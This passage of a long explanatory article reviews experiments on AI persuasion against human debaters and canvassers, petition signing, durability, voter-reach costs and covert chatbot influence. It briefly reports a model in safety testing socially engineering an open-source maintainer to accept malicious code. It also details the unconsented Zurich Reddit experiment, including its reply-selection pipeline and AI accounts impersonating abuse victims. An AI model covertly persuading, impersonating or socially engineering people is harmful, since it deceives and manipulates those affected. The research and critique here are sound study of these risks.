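- **Professional canvassers** worked for a British fundraising firm. The 19 who took part had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and they received the issues a week in advance.

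The researchers paid the canvassers £140 an hour and offered the experts bonuses of up to £1,000 for being persuasive. The AI side consisted of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers told them all to supply facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 experiments. The models had no reward model to choose their replies and no extra training in persuasion.

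| Human persuaders | AI's lead |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 pp |

The canvassers had a persuasive effect of 6.9 points, about half the AI's. They were still good persuaders by the standards of this research, since their effect was larger than that of an average message in the 2024 study of model size. The AI's result shows that a 14-minute chat can move strangers further than these experts did.

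The tournament was in effect a generate-and-test loop that selected people instead of arguments. In a held-out test, this selection cut the AI's lead from 8.2 to 5.6 points. The debaters did about a point better than the people selected.

Dropouts do not explain the AI's lead. About 5% of people left before giving a final rating, and in the first two experiments more of them left conversations with humans than with AI. The researchers checked whether this mattered using Lee bounds, a method that removes the most strongly persuaded people from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups have lost equal shares. The AI was still more persuasive. Fatigue among the human persuaders doesn't explain the lead either, because they were as effective late in their series of conversations as early on.

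These are averages, and the best expert may be much better than the average one, but finding out would take many more conversations. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each kind of persuader, or roughly 50 per canvasser. If ratings have a spread of 15 points after adjustment, as in the library example, each canvasser's score has a standard error of about 2 points. Even if all 19 were equally persuasive, the top scorer would seem about 4 points better than average by luck. An expert who appeared to match the AI would need a held-out test too.

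The AI's figures are also averages, and Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently more persuasive than the other models. All the models followed a single instruction. Chen and colleagues found that the facts instruction made GPT-5 considerably less persuasive than a plain request did, so some of the AI persuaders might have been more persuasive with a different instruction.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

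In the second experiment, the debaters got a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review how persuasive they had been in past conversations, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. This was the first time they had received feedback on how much they changed people's views.

After coaching, the debaters were 4.1 points behind the AI, compared with 4.6 before. That half-point improvement could be chance, since the margin of error for the canvassers' result was 1.6 points either way. The tool may have helped so little because it taught the debaters to imitate the AI, whose method depends on writing fast. A coach who had studied what persuades people in short messages might have helped more.

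The researchers then held the AI to the debaters' pace. Its messages had to average 51 words and arrive after about 92 seconds, the averages for the debaters in the first experiment. The delay was easy to impose, but the models were poor at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers changed the limit every day by the formula

next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the conversations already collected. If a model had averaged 61 words over the first 40% of its conversations, for example, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 61) ÷ 0.6 = 44 words. Over the whole experiment, its average would then approach 51.

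Under these conditions, the coached debaters matched the AI. The restriction therefore reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about 4 points, roughly its whole lead. It also cut the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

Extra claims seem to bring diminishing returns. If losing 25 claims accounts for the 4-point loss, each claim was worth about 0.16 points. In the 2025 experiments, where conversations contained fewer claims on average, each claim was associated with about 0.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that persuasion tracks the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 would help about as much as going from 20 to 40. A model that wrote even faster might therefore not be proportionally more persuasive, and at some point participants couldn't read everything it wrote.

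Coached humans and language models are very different persuaders, yet they had about the same effect with the same number of words and the same time. This suggests that both may have been close to the most that short, slow messages can achieve. But it is only one result, and the AI was still following an instruction to supply many facts, which suits long messages better than short ones. A team that searched for the best way to persuade in 51 words might well find something better.

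Much of the experts' disadvantage may have come from typing. Fifty-one words in 92 seconds is 33 words a minute, including the time to read and think. Human persuaders also couldn't prepare text, because the researchers disabled copying and pasting to prevent AI-written replies and didn't let them start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign volunteer who texts voters can usually paste in a prepared answer with the figures already checked. The researchers acknowledge that their rules may have slowed human persuaders down compared with settings like this.

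### Why the unrestricted AI persuaded more

The simplest explanation is that the AI gave people more reasons. Across the groups of humans and AI models, the number of claims they made accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasion. The relationship was about as strong among the humans alone as among the models. Once Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, they found no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders.

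Participants' ratings are consistent with this. When the researchers restricted the AI, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7. In a separate University of British Columbia study, described in the university's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), GPT-4 also made more arguments than its human rivals, writing eight sentences to their two. It offered practical help as well, such as naming vegan brands for someone considering the diet.

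However, the number of claims can't fully explain every contest. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and its human opponents wrote more. GPT-4 still beat them when it had personal details about them. It relied heavily on logic and facts, so the relevance of an argument may matter as well as the number of claims.

In the quiz study, Liu and colleagues found that confident wording explained Claude's success better than length did. They counted words such as "completely" and "totally", and hedges such as "maybe". When they analysed all their measures together, only the frequency of the most emphatic words helped explain why people followed Claude more often than they followed humans. Yet DeepSeek used such words more often than Claude and was less persuasive. People may also rely more on confidence in a trivia quiz, where they can't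 judge the answer for themselves, than in a discussion about the monarchy.

Speed might also make an AI more persuasive by leaving people less time to think of objections. An unrestricted AI answers within seconds, and reading its long messages takes most of a participant's attention. When it waits a minute and a half before each reply, the participant can use that time to think of counterarguments. The restriction changed both length and delay, so its result fits both this explanation and the first one.

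Alternatively, people may treat an AI partner differently, whatever it writes. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's starting view. People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

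The reason seems to be what people believe about machines. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones built in. Someone who disagrees with another person usually wants to change that person's mind, and rehearses the reasons for their own view while trying, but many people see no point in trying to persuade a machine.

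This could explain part of the AI's lead over the experts if participants guessed what they were talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't ask them to guess, because many took part in several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. They did ask how human the partner seemed, and the restricted AI scored 7.5 points higher than the unrestricted one. So short, slow messages made the AI seem more human while also removing claims and giving people time to think, and the experiment can't separate these three effects.

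Other evidence suggests that believing a partner is an AI has a modest effect. In the GPT-4 debates, people who thought they were facing an AI agreed more with it, although a well-written argument may also have led them to suspect an AI. When Salvi and colleagues adjusted for these beliefs, the increase in odds for GPT-4 with personal details fell only from 81% to 70%. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which conversations weakened belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognised their partner as an AI. The researchers interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?* also found little evidence that ChatGPT's persuasiveness depended on people knowing the source was an AI.

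These findings don't directly contradict Tomaino's, since people may argue back less about exercise routines than about long-held beliefs. The library team could separate the explanations with a single experiment. The same model would write long or short messages, sent immediately or after 90 seconds and labeled as human or AI, with every combination assigned at random. If long messages worked equally well at either speed and under either label, the number of claims would be the best explanation.

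### Raising money for charity

People can change their rating on a scale without giving anything up. Earlier work by the same group had also found that an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that fact-heavy conversations were less effective at prompting political action. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation.

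The researchers chose Save the Children as the charity to suit the human persuaders. AppcoUK, the firm that supplied the 18 canvassers, had raised money for it from 2016 to 2023, collecting £824,297 from 22,583 donors. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers instructed to explain what a single donation achieves in practice rather than supply as many facts as possible.

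People who talked to the AI donated 14.7 percentage points more of their bonus than people who talked to a canvasser, or about 15 pence more each. According to the paper, the AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but that ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence. In the June version of the paper, the AI's lead was 10.8 pence, and the canvassers raised donations by 6.4 pence compared with a neutral conversation, with a confidence interval of 0 to 12.8. The AI was many times as effective as the canvassers if the canvassers' true effect is close to zero, but less than twice as effective if it is close to 12.8 pence.

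The June version also shows where the extra money came from. The AI persuaded 6 percentage points more people to give something, and those who gave donated 12.9 pence more on average. Gaining donors matters more to most charities than getting larger donations, because someone who has given once is easier to ask again, but the experiment measured only one donation.

Participants also rated their partner on seven fundraising methods, such as stirring emotion, asking for a small commitment first, or helping the donor plan when to give. They rated the AI higher on all seven, although its instructions mentioned only one. These ratings are weak evidence about which methods worked. The AI may have used all seven well, but people who enjoyed a conversation also tend to rate everything about it more highly.

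### What was left months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back and asked for their opinions again, about ten months after the typical conversation in the first two experiments and about five months after those in the third. The AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

About 15% of the AI's effect therefore remained after ten months. For the 2025 conversations, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month, so most of the loss seems to happen in the first month. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues. The researchers also hadn't planned the ten-month follow-up in advance, and people who answer a survey that much later may differ from those who don't.

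The result doesn't show that AI persuasion lasts longer than human persuasion, because a human effect that faded at the same rate as the AI's would probably have gone undetected. The canvassers' effect of 6.9 points would have shrunk to about 1 point, and detecting a difference that small takes about 3,500 people per group by the formula used for the library tests.

About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, participants received another £1 and the same choice, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation on donations either. This may not matter to a fundraiser, since the charity keeps the money already given. But for someone who wants to change how people vote, a conversation in the last week of a campaign could matter more than one held the previous winter. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but these experiments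 tested only one on each issue.

The follow-up shows that estimates of an upper limit on persuasion need to include when the effect was measured. The AI's lead over experts was between 4 and 6 points when the conversation ended. Ten months later, it could not have been more than a point or two unless the human persuaders had moved people away from the position they were arguing for.

### Friends, voices and other experts

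Every human persuader in these experiments was a stranger. In ordinary life, people often change their minds because of someone they know, such as a friend, a doctor or a colleague whose judgment has proved sound. A stranger has to earn trust within 14 minutes, mostly by seeming well informed, which language models do well. The researchers accept that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts.

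The experiments also took place entirely in writing. Canvassers usually work face to face, where they can use their voice and respond to hesitation. They can't do either when typing, and they are also slower. People commonly speak at around 150 words a minute, more than four times the rate at which the debaters wrote, so a spoken contest could remove much of the experts' disadvantage. It would not necessarily close the gap, because an AI can speak too and a person still has to remember the facts.

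Some evidence suggests that voice and appearance matter less than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one large study in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and another in which careful, non-judgmental listening didn't make video conversations more persuasive. Neither study compared a person with an AI, so it is still unclear which would be more persuasive in spoken conversation.

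The stakes were also small. AppcoUK's past donors to Save the Children had given an average of £36.50 each, while participants in the experiment could give at most £1, which they had only just received. Linch argues that the paper overstates its result for this reason. Someone deciding about a few pence may follow a pleasant suggestion without much thought, but be more cautious about a monthly payment. The canvassers' skill may lie in overcoming that caution, and if so, they had little chance to use it in the experiment.

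The experts' training didn't fully match the task either. Competitive debaters learn to convince judges who compare both sides under agreed rules, but the participants were ordinary people who had their own views and heard from only one persuader. Canvassers know how to talk to strangers, but they specialise in asking for money rather than arguing about policies like the two-child benefit cap. The tournament selected people for the right task, but its winners had no professional experience. None of these groups had both long experience of changing political opinions and practice at doing it by text. Political consultants might come closer, but they did not take part. In a separate 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4's written messages beat those of political consultants on some issues.

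Linch distinguishes between the typical professional and the best human persuaders, such as Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion. The experiments show AI beating skilled professionals at a narrow task, but they don't test it against the very best. Linch ranks AI persuasion as a whole below that of the typical professional, giving more weight to its apparently modest influence in ordinary life. This ranking uses a much broader definition of persuasion, so it is compatible with AI having a clear lead in typed conversation.

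An exceptional persuader would be hard to study because measuring one person's effect takes so much of their time. With the same spread of 15 points, measuring it to within 2 points either way takes about 430 conversations, plus a similar number of people in a control group. At 14 minutes per conversation, the persuader would need to work for about 100 hours. Famous politicians are unlikely to agree to this, but researchers could run a longer tournament with thousands of entrants, let the finalists prepare text in advance, and pay them to practise with feedback for several months. If the winners still lost to an AI, poor selection or lack of practice could no longer explain the gap.

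## From paid surveys to ordinary life

Researchers paid nearly all the participants in these experiments to read an argument or talk to a persuader. A campaign or a fraudster has to win people's attention first, and usually cares more about what people do later than about how they answer a question straight afterwards. For opinions, a simple product shows how much this matters:

effect on a population = share of people reached × immediate effect on them × share of the effect that lasts.

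Suppose a chatbot shifts the opinions of the people who talk to it by 10 percentage points, 2% of a town talks to it, and 40% of the effect remains after a month. The town's average opinion is 0.08 points higher at that point. Most experiments measure only the immediate effect, and even that figure could be wrong if participants try to please the researchers or leave before the final question.

### Participants who guess what is wanted

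People may report a larger shift because they can guess what the researcher hopes to see, which psychologists call a demand effect. To test this directly, researchers could tell a random half of the participants that they expected ratings to rise and the other half that they expected ratings to fall. The gap between the two halves would show how much the researchers' stated expectations affect people's answers.

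The existing evidence is less direct. In the 2025 British experiments, models told to supply facts moved people about 6 points further than models told to listen first, although the models' aim should have been about equally obvious in both cases. Demand effects cannot easily explain that difference, but they may have raised both results by the same amount. *Just the facts* describes an experiment with 1,297 people that tested different versions of a conversation in which GPT-4 argued against a conspiracy theory. The persuasive effect survived most of the changes, which makes it less likely that one suggestive feature of the design produced it.

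A public website called DebunkBot provides evidence from unpaid participants. Visitors describe a conspiracy theory they find credible, rate their confidence in it, and discuss it with a model that argues against it. The welcome page invites them to test their beliefs against an AI. Dollman (2025) points out in *Debunkbot Analysis* that this wording suggests that people who hold on to their belief have won, so any demand effect should have favoured no change. Even so, 61% of those who finished and shared their data became less certain, 23% didn't change and 17% became more certain.

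These percentages don't measure a persuasive effect, because the site had no control group. The visitors were mostly highly educated Democrats who arrived after press coverage, and some were evidently joking. The site does show that people report changing their minds even when they aren't paid.

### People who leave early

Selective dropout can create an effect where none exists. Suppose a treatment group would have averaged 58 on the final question if no one had dropped out, but 5% of them, who would have answered 20, leave in irritation. Those who remain average 60, so the departures add 2 points to the measured effect.

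One check, also used in the 2025 British experiments, is to assume that the people who left didn't change their minds. PsyPost reports that the result held under this assumption in the 955-participant experiment behind *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. This is a fairly mild test, since people who left in irritation may have moved away from the persuader's position.

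Dropout during a paid conversation is usually only 3% to 5%, which makes the comparison with the control group fairer, but follow-up surveys lose many more people. In an experiment on immigration policy in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), 3,412 of 5,198 participants answered again after five weeks. Unpaid visitors are even harder to keep. Most of the more than 30,000 people who visited DebunkBot's website in its first few months left without finishing. Low dropout in a paid survey is therefore weak evidence of how many people would stay in the conversation by choice.

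### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

The best-known evidence that an AI conversation can have a lasting effect comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against those reasons, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% relative to its initial level, so someone who started at 80 on the 0–100 scale would end at about 64. The effect was still present two months later.

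*Science* later published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* about the paper. Phelan wrote that the analysis had not applied the screening rules as the paper described them, and that a programming error had added extraneous rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people and still show a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months.

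Independent replications are more reassuring than a reanalysis of the same data. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

Changes in people's opinions on policy seem to fade faster than changes in their belief in conspiracy theories. In the British experiments of 2025, less than half of a conversation's effect on policy opinions remained after one month. A conspiracy theory often rests on a few factual claims, so answering them may remove the person's reasons for believing it. Opinions on policy also depend on values, and people keep hearing arguments about policies in the news.

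The choice of measure affects how fast a persuasive effect seems to fade. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot's effect on a five-point index of three questions about immigrants and college costs fell from 0.36 to 0.21 points in five weeks, so 57% remained. Its effect on the share of people who supported one of the policies, lower college fees for immigrants without legal status, fell from about 13 percentage points to 5, so 38% remained. The effect of a video of a human advocate faded at about the same rate, which suggests that rapid fading isn't unique to AI.

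### Voters in three elections

Most persuasion experiments concern policies that many participants have rarely thought about, but voters usually know much more about the candidates in a national election. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) summarises experiments published in *Nature* in 2025 that tested AI persuasion during real campaigns. In the United States, researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations before the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections moved people by about 10 points.

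The smaller American effect fits the idea that firm opinions are harder to move, although the countries differed in many other ways. The experiments show that conversations can shift preferences even during a campaign, but they don't measure how many votes change as a result. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on the scale still prefers Trump, and researchers can't check how participants voted because the ballot is secret.

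The American effect was about four times the average for political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, but that ratio depends on which advertisements are used for comparison. In a second experiment with 5,267 people, Chen and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign videos on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot and the videos persuaded about the same share of people, and the videos did slightly better on a five-point scale.

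### Signing a real petition

Signing a petition is a bigger commitment than moving a survey slider, because it means giving an organisation one's name. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models could persuade British adults to sign one of ten real petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. The control group talked with a model about a neutral topic. Conversations lasted about seven minutes. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click the final button. They could stop at any point.

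| Outcome | Effect of the persuasive conversation |
|---|---|
| *First experiment, September 2025* | |
| Signed the petition | +12.8 pp |
| Kept a donation with the petition's sponsor when offered another charity | +11.3 pp |
| Share of a bonus donated to the sponsor | +4.9 pp |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money (maximum 100) | +2.3 clicks |
| *Second experiment, March 2026* | |
| Signed the petition | +19.7 pp |
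| Gave a 25p donation to the sponsor | +6.1 pp |

Faisal (2026), in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, reports that the share who signed rose from about 21% to about 40% among 14,779 people. That increase matches only the second experiment, which collected 9,950 responses. The figure of 14,779 is the total number of participants across both experiments, and the first produced a much smaller rise.

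New persuasion strategies explain only part of the difference between the two experiments. Both experiments included an instruction to supply facts about the issue, and its effect on signing rose from about 12 points to 16. The models and some of the petitions had also changed.

Dropout cannot explain the result. In the second experiment, 2.9% of people left after the researchers assigned them to a group. In the worst case, nobody who left the treatment group would have signed, and everyone who left the control group would have. If both groups lost 2.9%, the signing rates would then be about 39% in the treatment group and 23% in the control group, and the effect would still be nearly 16 points.

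Demand effects are harder to rule out. Participants saw the petition in a paid survey, just after a chatbot had urged them to sign, and some may have thought that signing was part of the job. In the control group, 21% signed after a chat about something like recycling, which suggests that the setting made signing unusually easy. The actions that took money or effort changed less, and the effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty. The experiments show that a conversation can prompt an easy action that is one click away, but not that it would get people to volunteer or change how they vote.

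### Why opinion and action came apart

The conversations increased both support for the petitions and the number of signatures, but the methods that worked best for one did not work best for the other. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These correlations are very imprecise because there were so few conditions. The 95% confidence interval for the second runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so that result alone would not rule out a strong relationship.

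Comparing the strategies directly provides better evidence. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions, as in earlier experiments, but it was the worst of the eight for signatures:

| Strategy | Effect on signing |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +23.7 pp |
| Plan when, where and how to act | +21.2 pp |
| Build up from small commitments to larger ones | +20.6 pp |
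| Supply facts about the issue | +16.2 pp |

Across conditions, the amount participants said they had learned also correlated strongly with the effect on opinion (0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments), but slightly negatively with the effect on signing.

Hackenburg and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that opinions changed mainly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already did. Imagine two residents in the library example. One moves from 20 to 40 on the agreement scale but still wouldn't sign. The other stays at 90 and signs because the chatbot asked at the right moment. The average opinion rises by 10 points and half the group signs, but the resident who signed isn't the one whose opinion changed.

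A generate-and-test loop that scores arguments by their effect on opinions may select the wrong strategy for changing behaviour. A team that wanted signatures but used opinions as its score could have chosen the instruction to supply facts, and ended up 7.5 points below the best strategy for getting signatures. An upper limit measured for opinions therefore doesn't apply to behaviour. The limit for signing also depends on how many people already agree but haven't yet acted.

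Persuasion can also change what people believe more than what they do, which can limit harm. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. But when participants then wrote mock social media posts, arguments against the theory had a large effect on what they wrote, while arguments for it had little. People may hesitate to publicly repeat a doubtful claim even after coming to find it more likely, but mock posts cannot show what they would share with real friends.

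### What it costs to reach a voter

Even a very persuasive chatbot has no effect on people who never talk to it. Chen and colleagues therefore divide political persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and combine them in one figure:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ effect on each person reached.

To find the cost of reaching people, the researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting users to chat with a political chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message, which comes to $3.68 per conversation, including 5 cents for computing. They assumed that each conversation had the same effect they had measured in their survey about a month later, 5 percentage points. On that assumption, persuading one person takes 20 conversations and costs about $74. Offering people a dollar to chat reduced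 the cost to $53, and recruiting through Prolific reduced it to $48.

For comparison, the researchers estimated the cost of video advertisements that YouTube viewers cannot skip. Campaign professionals put the price at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each. In the survey, a video had a lasting effect of about 5 percentage points, the same as the chatbot, but participants had to watch it and were told to pay attention. The researchers therefore asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain in real life. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest figure, which gives an effect of 0.05 percentage points and a cost of $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter.

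The headline result, that chatbots cost $48 to $74 and advertisements $100, depends on treating the two unequally. The researchers reduced the survey effect of the video by 99% and didn't reduce that of the chatbot at all. The table shows what happens with the experts' median:

| Method | Cost per person reached | Share of survey effect that survives | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
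| Video advertisement | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | 14% | $7 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 14% | $526 |

Advertisements become cheaper than every chatbot option if just over 2% of their survey effect carries over to ordinary life, and only the most pessimistic expert estimates are lower than that. Chatbots may well keep more of their effect than videos do, since people who reply are at least paying attention. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their Prolific participants engaged more willingly than the people they reached through Meta, so 100% is probably too high an estimate for chatbots. The term "persuaded voter" also overstates the result, because the experiment measured support for a policy, not votes.

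Chatbots are limited more by how many people they can reach than by price. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If half of all American adults saw the advertisement and responded at the same rate, about 1.1 million would hold such a conversation and about 57,000 would change their minds. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, of whom chatbots could persuade 5,500.

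### The missing effects of 2026

By late 2026, several writers were asking why such large laboratory effects were so hard to see outside the laboratory. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looks at the American midterm elections that November. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. Yet Republicans lost heavily, and polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

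An enormous effect might have shown up in those results, but a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. We can also learn little about conversations from the results, because an advertisement made with AI is still a short message that viewers cannot reply to.

Tadepalli also cites a closer test, in which campaigns used chatbots to text voters. One campaign reported that 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. If the chatbot won over 20% of the people who replied, about the same share as the most successful conversations in the 2025 laboratory tests, support among all targeted voters would rise by only 0.34 percentage points. A four-point polling error would hide a change that small, so the lack of a visible swing doesn't show that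 the conversations failed to persuade.

A campaign could measure the effect with a randomised trial, but detecting a 0.34-point difference would take about 340,000 voters in each group. It would be cheaper to randomise people after they replied, giving half of them a persuasive chatbot and half a neutral one. Detecting a 5-point effect would then take about 1,600 people per group, so the campaign would have to text about 185,000 voters.

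OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that had used its models covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was responding. This is good evidence that fluent text doesn't attract an audience by itself. It is weaker evidence about what the best operations can do, because a successful covert campaign is less likely to appear in such a report.

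Linch also sees little influence in ordinary life. Simon's explanation is that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive. Simon expects the same problem to limit beneficial uses, such as helping people quit smoking.

There are two main replies. The first is that campaigns have barely begun to use the technology. Bailey and Torres expect voice and chat agents to move from experiments to the core of political campaigns. The second, mentioned earlier, is that laboratory tests understate what models can do. Linch cites a covert experiment on Reddit in which AI accounts seem to have done better than laboratory tests had suggested. Published studies also tend to use models that are months or years old.

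The replies concern different factors in the product at the start of this section. Better elicitation would increase the immediate effect, and wider use would increase the share of people reached. A reply rate of 1.7% could become ten times larger, but an immediate effect of 15 points could not, because the scale has only 100 points. If AI persuasion becomes a major force in elections, it will therefore probably be mostly because it reaches more people.

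Elections may also be the wrong place to look for some kinds of harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of extremists using it to expand recruitment. During the institute's own testing, a model tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project, through social engineering, to accept malicious code. Attempts like these can do damage if they succeed with one person, and opinion polls would not detect them. These cases show that people and models have tried such things, but not how often they succeed or whether AI makes success more likely.

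### Conversations people start themselves

Anyone who controls a chatbot that people already use, such as the company that runs it, could try to influence its users without buying advertisements to reach them. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (April 2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra examined whether chatbots use persuasive techniques when nobody has asked them to. They turned 40 popular Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into questions. Five models answered, while another program played the user in one of 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. This produced 6,000 conversations, including a comparison set in which the models had instructions to persuade. A language model then labelled the replies using a list of 40 techniques.

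All but three of the models' 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 human replies to the same Reddit posts. The most common was logical appeal, which appeared in 69% of the models' replies and 23% of the human ones. People relied more on negative emotions and personal experience. In conversations about mental health, 53% of the models' replies contained encouragement.

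The audit shows that chatbots routinely give reasons and frame issues in particular ways, but not that they push people towards any position. It counts giving a reason as a logical appeal, so almost any helpful answer contains a persuasive technique by its definition. The users were also simulated, and the audit didn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

When the researchers told the models to persuade, logical appeals became more common and invitations to reflect fell from about 21% of replies to 4%. A chatbot secretly instructed to persuade might therefore be recognisable by its style across many conversations, even if no single reply revealed the instruction.

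The eight-week experiment mentioned earlier suggests that covert persuasion would be weak, about a tenth as strong as one open conversation in a survey. But it could still shift average opinion more than open conversations do if it reached many more people. If an open conversation moves people by 10 points and covert persuasion moves them by 1 point, a covertly persuasive chatbot used by 40% of a population would shift average opinion by 0.4 points. A text-message campaign that held open conversations with the 1.7% of people who replied would shift it by 0.17 points. A company could detect a 0.4-point shift by randomly giving different versions of its chatbot to tens of thousands of users and surveying them afterwards. Outsiders who saw only election results or opinion polls would probably miss it.

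## Consent, deception and the release of persuasive systems

Researchers can avoid much of the artificiality of a paid survey by not telling people they are in an experiment. A team from the University of Zurich did this between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum where people award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. The forum has almost four million members, and none of them had agreed to take part.

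### The covert experiment on Reddit

The team's unpublished summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how its accounts replied to 1,061 posts:

1. A program skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. It assigned each remaining post at random to one of three groups. In the generic group, the models saw only the post. In the personalised group, they also saw the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the third group, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.
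3. The models wrote 16 candidate replies.
4. A language model acting as judge compared the candidates two at a time in a knockout tournament.
5. One of the team's accounts posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

| Source of the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
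| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Forum members | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The experiment used best-of-k selection with a machine judge on people going about their ordinary lives. A knockout tournament works well only if the judge is good. If the judge picks the more persuasive of two replies 60% of the time, the best of the 16 replies survives all four rounds only 13% of the time (0.6⁴), compared with 6% by chance. All three groups used the tournament, so the experiment doesn't show how much selection added.

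The accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The forum's moderators made the experiment public on 26 April 2025 and complained to the university. They said they were happy to help researchers who asked first but would not accept the manipulation of their members. The forum bans AI-written comments, and Reddit bans misleading impersonation.

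The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study. They argued that disclosing the use of AI would have made it impractical, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. A university ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher but at first opposed suppressing the results because it considered them important and the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, replied that deceiving people without their consent is not "low risk".

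Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university then told 404 Media that the results would remain unpublished and that it was investigating how the team had conducted the research.

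### Whether realism justified it

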